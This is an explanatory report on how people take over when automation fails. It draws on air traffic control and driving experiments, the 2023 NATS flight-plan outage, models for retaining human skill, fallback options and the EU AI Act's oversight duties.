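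The other experiment tested whether a better display could reduce the harm. Forty-eight people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Its advice was perfect for several blocks, then it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the traffic from the side, including climbs and descents that the usual radar view does not show.

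People did much worse at this first failure than when the aid's advice was correct. The side view removed a large part of this loss and slightly improved routine performance. Wickens presented the side view as a way to keep the benefits of automation without its usual drawbacks, since designers would not have to make the aid do less. The experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it does not show whether the degree of automation caused the original loss. The side view might also help after a total failure, because it shows the aircraft themselves rather than the aid's conclusions about them.

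### Missed conflicts in simulated air traffic control

Shayne Loft's research group in Australia has studied how return-to-manual performance differs between people and within the same person over time. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), participants managed aircraft in a simulated sector with an aid that detected and resolved conflicts. When the aid missed a conflict, they had to intervene. Participants periodically rated their trust in the aid, their workload and their fatigue, and the researchers tested whether these ratings predicted how well participants handled the next miss.

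When people trusted the aid more than they usually did, they were slower to step in afterwards. This held only for people whose average trust was at or above the group average. Workload made no difference.

The analysis compares each person with their own average, so the result cannot be explained by trusting people being slower in general. This makes it better evidence than a correlation across people, although the researchers did not manipulate trust and something else may have changed along with it. Practice is an unlikely explanation because it should have made people faster as the session went on. Practice might explain the stranger result that people with low average fatigue responded better when they were more tired than usual, since tiredness and practice both build up over a session.

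Loft's group suggests that future systems could monitor people for such vulnerable states and hand work back to them before a failure. A person's trust, instead of their missed faults, would then trigger a manual interval. Trust could be easier to measure than detection when faults are rare, because a person can rate their trust at any time. But the rating predicted slower responses in only some people, so it would be a rough guide to when someone needed practice.

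Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, first tested how well people could judge, without automation, whether two aircraft would reach an intersection at the same time. The same people then supervised automation that did some or all of the work of detecting and resolving conflicts. When the automation failed, those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately.

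This seems inconsistent with the finding that extra manual practice did not help people supervise the gauges. However, an off-centre pointer is easy to recognise, while recognising a conflict between two converging aircraft takes judgement, so skill can matter more. Griffiths and colleagues also compared people who already differed in ability, and the more able may have been better at supervising for other reasons. Skill did not explain a substantial part of the differences, some of which may come from how often people looked at the traffic. A test of judging pairs of aircraft would not measure that.

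In both experiments, "failure" means that the aid missed a conflict but went on working. They show who is likely to catch a conflict the aid missed, not how well anyone would manage the sector without it. Trust in the aid should matter little once people know it has stopped, but high trust could delay their discovery of a silent failure.

Skill and manual practice should both matter more after a total failure, because once people know they have to find every conflict themselves, the main difficulty is recognising one. A test of manual skill that only modestly predicts how well people supervise an aid could therefore be a much better predictor of how well they would perform without one.

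## What a fallback procedure has to provide

After an aid fails, people need notice that it has stopped, time to reorient and a manageable workload, as well as skill. A fallback procedure, the planned way to continue or safely stop the work when automation fails, has to provide all of this. It also has to cover the return of the automation, which can cause new problems.

Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, developed a framework for recovery from automation failure for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They drew on published research and 31 interviews with controllers, engineers and managers at four control centres. In their framework, once somebody detects the problem, controllers work out what information they can still trust while engineers look for the cause. Controllers have to limit the effect on aircraft quickly, but engineers may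 need much longer to repair the equipment. People short of time may act before they know the cause. At FirstEnergy in 2003, technicians worked on the repair while the operators, who should have been limiting the harm, did not know anything was broken.

A failure in Britain 20 years later shows what happens when people do know that the automation has failed. NATS is the company that controls civil aircraft flying over the UK. On the morning of 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, its flight-plan processing system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. To find where the flight would leave UK airspace, the software chose a waypoint with the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. In the original plan, DVL was Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The system shut itself down to avoid sending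 bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the system typically processed 800 plans an hour in busy periods, and that staff could process about 60 by hand. The outage is a well-documented case of people taking over an entire automated task at short notice, but they were entering data rather than looking for faults, so it provides no detection rate.

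### Making the failure known

Engineers and flight-plan staff at NATS received an alert as soon as the system stopped, at 08:32. They didn't know why it had stopped, because the log recorded an error without identifying the flight plan responsible. On-site engineers tried restarting the software, then called a specialist who was at home. He arrived at 11:47, after remote attempts had failed. Nobody called the manufacturer until 12:39, and the manufacturer's engineers found a remedy in about 20 minutes. NATS concluded that an earlier call would probably have shortened the outage. A fallback procedure can easily address this delay by setting a time limit for each stage of support.

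Airlines and airports learned of the problem much later than the engineers. The first formal notice went out at 10:45, and some smaller companies heard from the media first. Airlines told the Civil Aviation Authority's review panel that they would rather be warned early, even if the problem then caused no disruption. NATS feared that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. Both positions are reasonable, but an airline can prepare spare crews without cancelling anything, so an early warning need not be disruptive. The panel recommended earlier notices and regular updates.

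A silent failure is harder to handle. Shorrock and Straeter advised that nobody should have to notice an absence of feedback or a subtle change in information. An automatic tester can send the aid an artificial fault at regular intervals and sound a separate alarm if the aid does not respond. With a test every ten minutes, operators would learn within about ten minutes that the aid had stopped, even if real faults occurred only once a month. FirstEnergy's operators worked for nearly an hour and a half without knowing that their alarm software had failed. The tester can also fail, and Shorrock and Straeter warned that each added monitor gives people one more component to watch.

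They also predicted that, as hardware improved, total losses would make up a smaller share of failures and corrupted, duplicated or late data a larger one. Checking only whether the aid responds would miss many of these data faults. Gan and Gan suggest regularly scoring an automated checker on new cases with known answers, which can reveal that it has become less accurate while still appearing to work.

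### Time to reorient

Studies of automated driving show that people need time to regain full control even after a clear announcement. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 people in a moving simulator and had them answer trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. When the car sounded a chime and displayed a message before events such as roadworks or a slow vehicle, drivers took over in 4.1 seconds on average. But many needed more than 20 seconds to look at the road normally again, and their steering stayed unusually variable for up to 30 seconds. The researchers concluded that drivers might be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking control, during which a car at 65 miles an hour travels roughly 440 to 730 metres.

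Some of the delay in gaze may come from the method. Schwarz and colleagues averaged gaze over a running 17-second window and estimated when drivers would be looking at the road 70% of the time. If the window covered the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who instantly went from looking at the road 10% of the time to 80% would still take about 15 seconds to reach that level. The steering evidence is separate, but it compares variation across drivers in the first and second half-minute, so it does not give a precise recovery time. The experiment shows that driving took a while to settle, but it included no emergency just after a takeover, so it does not show how many drivers would have crashed.

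Schwarz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a similar delay, in which drivers took about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car. A five-second warning can therefore be long enough for drivers to put their hands on the wheel but too short for them to understand the traffic. The automation should either warn them much earlier or keep the car safe while they regain control, for example by slowing down in its lane.

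Air traffic controllers had more time in 2023 because their computers stored flight data for the next four hours. But the data became less accurate from the moment processing stopped, because aircraft kept changing speed, height and route. NATS found that its staff had different ideas about how long they could rely on the stored data. Some expected to need flight restrictions only near the end of the four hours. Control room staff planned to act earlier, partly because many aircraft take off hours before they reach the UK. The first restrictions took effect at 11:00, about two and a half hours after the failure.

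The Civil Aviation Authority's panel asked whether storing more data would help. NATS replied that after about two hours staff could no longer keep up with the changes by hand, however much data the system had stored. A fallback procedure should therefore state how long people can safely use the stored data, which may be much less than the time until it runs out.

### Reducing the work

Staff could enter only 60 of the 800 plans arriving each hour, so the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour, a gap they could not have closed by working faster. NATS and EUROCONTROL instead limited the number of flights, lowering the limit as they lost usable data. The first limit was 360 flights an hour, about 75% of expected demand. They reduced it to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00.

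Staff also changed the order in which they entered data, putting aircraft already flying towards the UK ahead of plans for later departures. Shorrock and Straeter describe the same pattern in air traffic control generally, where controllers respond to equipment failure by concentrating on keeping aircraft apart and giving little thought to the most direct route. A procedure can list in advance which tasks to drop, so that people don't have to decide under pressure.

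The limits could not apply to aircraft already in the air or to those departing from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions, which is a good reason to act before the manual workload reaches its maximum. NATS staff could also use their judgement, and they exempted 365 flights they thought they could handle safely.

Nobody reported a safety incident caused by the outage. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. As intended, the fallback protected safety by giving up most of the service.

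Another way to reduce work is to show people fewer alerts when they are busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarine crews who review cyber-security alerts. Their system would estimate the crew's workload from conditions such as depth and nearby traffic, and hold back low-value alerts when the workload was high. It would raise alerts more readily when the submarine's communications left it exposed to attack. They have not tested whether these conditions predict how well people review alerts. Because software chooses the alerts, the method could help with an overload but not with the loss of that software.

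### Keeping enough people who can do the work

NATS had seven terminals for entering full flight plans at its main centre. If all seven were in use, 60 plans an hour meant one plan per terminal about every seven minutes. Its other centre also had terminals, but the staff there had not trained to enter complete plans.

NATS told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that reaching 80% of the automatic system's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff, on call day and night for the busiest seven months of the year. They would cost £10.75 million a year, and NATS argued that they would make too many errors. The panel agreed that such a large reserve was unjustified on both safety and cost grounds.

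Extra staff who could have prevented all £75–100 million of the losses would pay for themselves if such an outage happened more than once every seven to nine years. The system had run for almost five years without causing a delay, but that is too short a record to rule out outages at that rate. However, a reserve at 80% capacity would not have prevented every loss, and the concern about errors would remain. Two hundred people who almost never entered a flight plan would also need regular practice.

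Gan and Gan developed a model for deciding how much human skill to keep. It applies to people who look for errors with the help of an automated checker, and it starts from the share of errors they must detect when the checker is unavailable. A detection target means little without a limit on false alarms, because someone who rejects everything finds every error. The model therefore uses a standard measure of how well people distinguish good work from bad:

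*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. For 80% detection with 5% false alarms, *d*′ = 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.487. Gan and Gan square this number, giving about 6.19, because under their assumptions the squared values from independent sources of evidence add. In their illustration, people without specialist training contribute 0.25. If the failed checker contributes nothing, specialist expertise has to supply the remaining 5.9 or so. A 50% target at the same false-alarm rate would require about 2.5 from specialists, so raising the target to 80% takes about 2.4 times as much expertise.

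Accepting a 20% false-alarm rate lowers the expertise needed for 80% detection to about 2.6 units. But if people check 1,000 items an hour and 16 contain errors, they would raise about 197 false alarms an hour instead of 49. An organisation that is already short of staff may be unable to follow them all up.

Expertise shrinks without practice. Gan and Gan give an example in which it shrinks by 10% each period and new training has no effect for four periods. If the required amount is 1, an organisation that starts with exactly that much has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 at the next three decisions. To meet the requirement at all four, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. Training that begins when the checker fails takes effect too late for these four decisions, but training already under way can help if it finishes in time.

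With these figures, people who start exactly at the 80% target would detect only about 69% of errors by the fourth decision. They would have to start at about 89% to stay at or above 80% throughout. The 10% loss and the length of a period are hypothetical, so an organisation would have to measure its own.

The model also shows why a sensible organisation might keep too little human skill. When the checker improves, human expertise prevents fewer errors in routine work, so maintaining it becomes harder to justify. In a simulation, Gan and Gan compared organisations that bore the full cost of their errors. The one with the best checker detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5% when it first failed. The one with the weakest checker detected 86.8% and 75.0%. Averaged over time, the organisation with the best checker still missed fewer errors. A regulator who cares about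 performance during an outage therefore has to set a separate minimum for that performance.

These results come from a model, so they don't show that real organisations lose skill this quickly. The model also assumes that people know the checker has failed. The calculation of the initial reserve leaves out any skill people regain by doing the work during an outage. Gan and Gan acknowledge that this regained skill would reduce the reserve needed.

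People may also lack information they once had. Shorrock and Straeter describe a centre that lost 60 communication lines for six to eight hours. Controllers no longer had the airports' direct numbers because they had always used speed dials, so supervisors had to give them the numbers.

### The cost of recovering on the job

Suppose 16 faults occur every hour and an organisation wants people to find 80% of them. When the aid stops, they find 50% in the first hour and ten percentage points more in each hour after that.

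| Hour after the failure | Detection rate | Faults missed | Extra misses compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 70% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 0 |

The operators reach the 80% detection target in the fourth hour, after missing 9.6 more faults than the target allows. That is twice as many misses as they would have had at 80% from the start. If detection rose smoothly instead of in hourly steps, the extra misses would be 7.2. A refresher course that took effect in the fourth hour would prevent none of these extra misses.

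Preparation that raised the starting detection rate to 60% would halve the extra misses to 4.8. Doubling the speed of recovery would reduce them only to 6.4, because it would not change the first hour, when half of the extra misses occur. Halving the workload to eight faults an hour would also reduce them to 4.8, even if people still found the same share of faults.

A second checker could do more. If two people examined everything and missed faults independently, together they would find 75% of them in the first hour and 84% in the second, leaving only 0.8 extra misses. Real colleagues would probably do worse, since a fault that is hard for one person is often hard for another. Double checking would also require twice as many staff while the aid was unavailable.

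### Restoring the automation

Repairing an aid can start a second disruption if the original cause remains. In 2023, engineers stopped new messages from reaching the flight-plan system, but the faulty plan was in a different queue. Whenever they reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. Staff believed no data was getting through and wrongly ruled out a single bad plan as the cause. The manufacturer's engineers recognised the problem because they understood how the two systems worked together.

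After isolating the plan, NATS ran a batch of test plans at 13:26, checked the results and returned the system to service at 14:27. A login problem had added to the delay because engineers had started a server that lacked the password database and so could not verify passwords. NATS began to ease the flight limits at 15:24 and removed the last of them at 18:03. This gradual return let controllers check that the restored data was reliable before traffic increased.

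A fallback procedure should also cover the return to automation. Shorrock and Straeter noted that research rarely addresses this stage. They cited a warning that controllers busy with manual work might be unable to enter all the current traffic data the repaired system needs, and might have to continue by hand until traffic allowed a return. The procedure should therefore specify who updates the system and who decides that people can rely on it again. Drivers in an earlier experiment soon stopped watching the road after a fault had passed, so a restored aid probably also needs extra checking for a while.

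Airlines needed help for longer than the control room staff did. NATS ended its airline briefings at 15:00, while the traffic limits were still in force. At 20:30, Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of about 20 because airlines had already changed their plans. Better forecasts of when capacity would return might have let airlines use more of it.

### What the options cost

Organisations can prepare people to take over, make a takeover less likely, or arrange for the work to stop safely.

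| Option | What it provides | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual work | Practice on real cases | More missed faults while the aid is off |
| Drills with the aid off | Practice and a test of the whole procedure | Staff time; planned drills do not test noticing |
| Planted faults | Practice and a measured detection rate | Covers only the planted kinds of fault |
| Deliberately variable reliability | A reason to keep checking | The aid catches fewer faults |
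| Independent backup automation | Continued service without a takeover | Development cost; shared weaknesses |
| Safe shutdown without human rescue | Protection that needs no human skill | Loss of service; some work cannot stop |

Scheduled manual work can add many missed faults. Suppose a person working with the aid finds 95% of 16 faults an hour, while the person alone finds 80%. Each manual hour then adds 2.4 missed faults, so an hour of practice a week adds 9.6 in four weeks, as many as the entire shortfall in the outage above. Such practice therefore makes sense mainly where a later check catches the misses. The size of its benefit is also uncertain, because the evidence on manual intervals is mixed.

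Drills on recorded or simulated cases avoid this problem because nobody depends on the result. They can also test equipment and communication. During the 2023 outage, the telephone conference system could not handle the number of airlines and airports that joined. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel thought that realistic testing should have revealed this, and it recommended regular rehearsals across the industry. Training studies suggest that drills should include unexpected failures and cover every function that matters.

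Planted faults are known errors that an organisation inserts into work it has otherwise verified. They show whether people are still good enough to take over, but only if the aid is off during the test. With 100 planted faults and a true detection rate of 80%, the measured rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Gan and Gan recommend including cases without faults too, to count false alarms. The organisation must also remove every planted fault before it can do harm.

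Deliberately varying an aid's reliability looks much less attractive. In the 2007 experiment by Singh, Singh and Saha, people with the variable aid found more of the faults it missed, but the aid was less reliable overall, so person and aid together found about 88% of faults, compared with about 93% for the constant aid. Even if the variable group kept its whole advantage after a total failure, the aid would have to be out of service nearly a fifth of the time before the variable version led to more faults being found overall.

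Conklin and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which the system regularly makes people review cases that the AI would otherwise handle alone. They say this keeps the automation's reliability variable. Extra reviews do not change how often the AI is right, but they may help keep people in practice. The system could also hide the AI's answer until the person has given theirs, which would provide unaided practice without discarding the AI's findings.

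Independent backup automation would have been the most direct protection in 2023. The existing backup had its own power supply and data feed but ran the same software, so it guarded against broken hardware but not against a programming error. A shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Two systems that each fail on one day in 1,000 will both fail on one day in a million if their failures are independent, but on about one day in 10,000 if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause.

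NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that it does not do so more widely mainly because of the cost of developing, integrating and approving a second program. The panel recommended a review of that policy. It also thought the system should have set the faulty plan aside, which might have prevented this outage without a second program.

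Safe shutdown is the best choice where stopping does little harm, since it does not depend on anyone's attention or skill. The simulated car in the experiment by Schwarz and colleagues would have slowed and pulled over if a driver had not responded, though no driver needed this. Air traffic control cannot stop while aircraft are in the air, so it has to combine a partial shutdown with manual work. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it can safely delay a decision, suspend the service or get independent help in time. An organisation should find out which of these it can do before spending heavily on retraining.

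### Requirements in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers part of this for AI systems it classes as high-risk. As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

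Under Article 15, developers may meet the general duty to make a system robust by using technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require every organisation to have a backup plan. Gan and Gan also note that the Act does not specify how people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that competence for a period when the AI is unavailable. A company could therefore assign trained overseers without ever measuring how many faults they find unaided.

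None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
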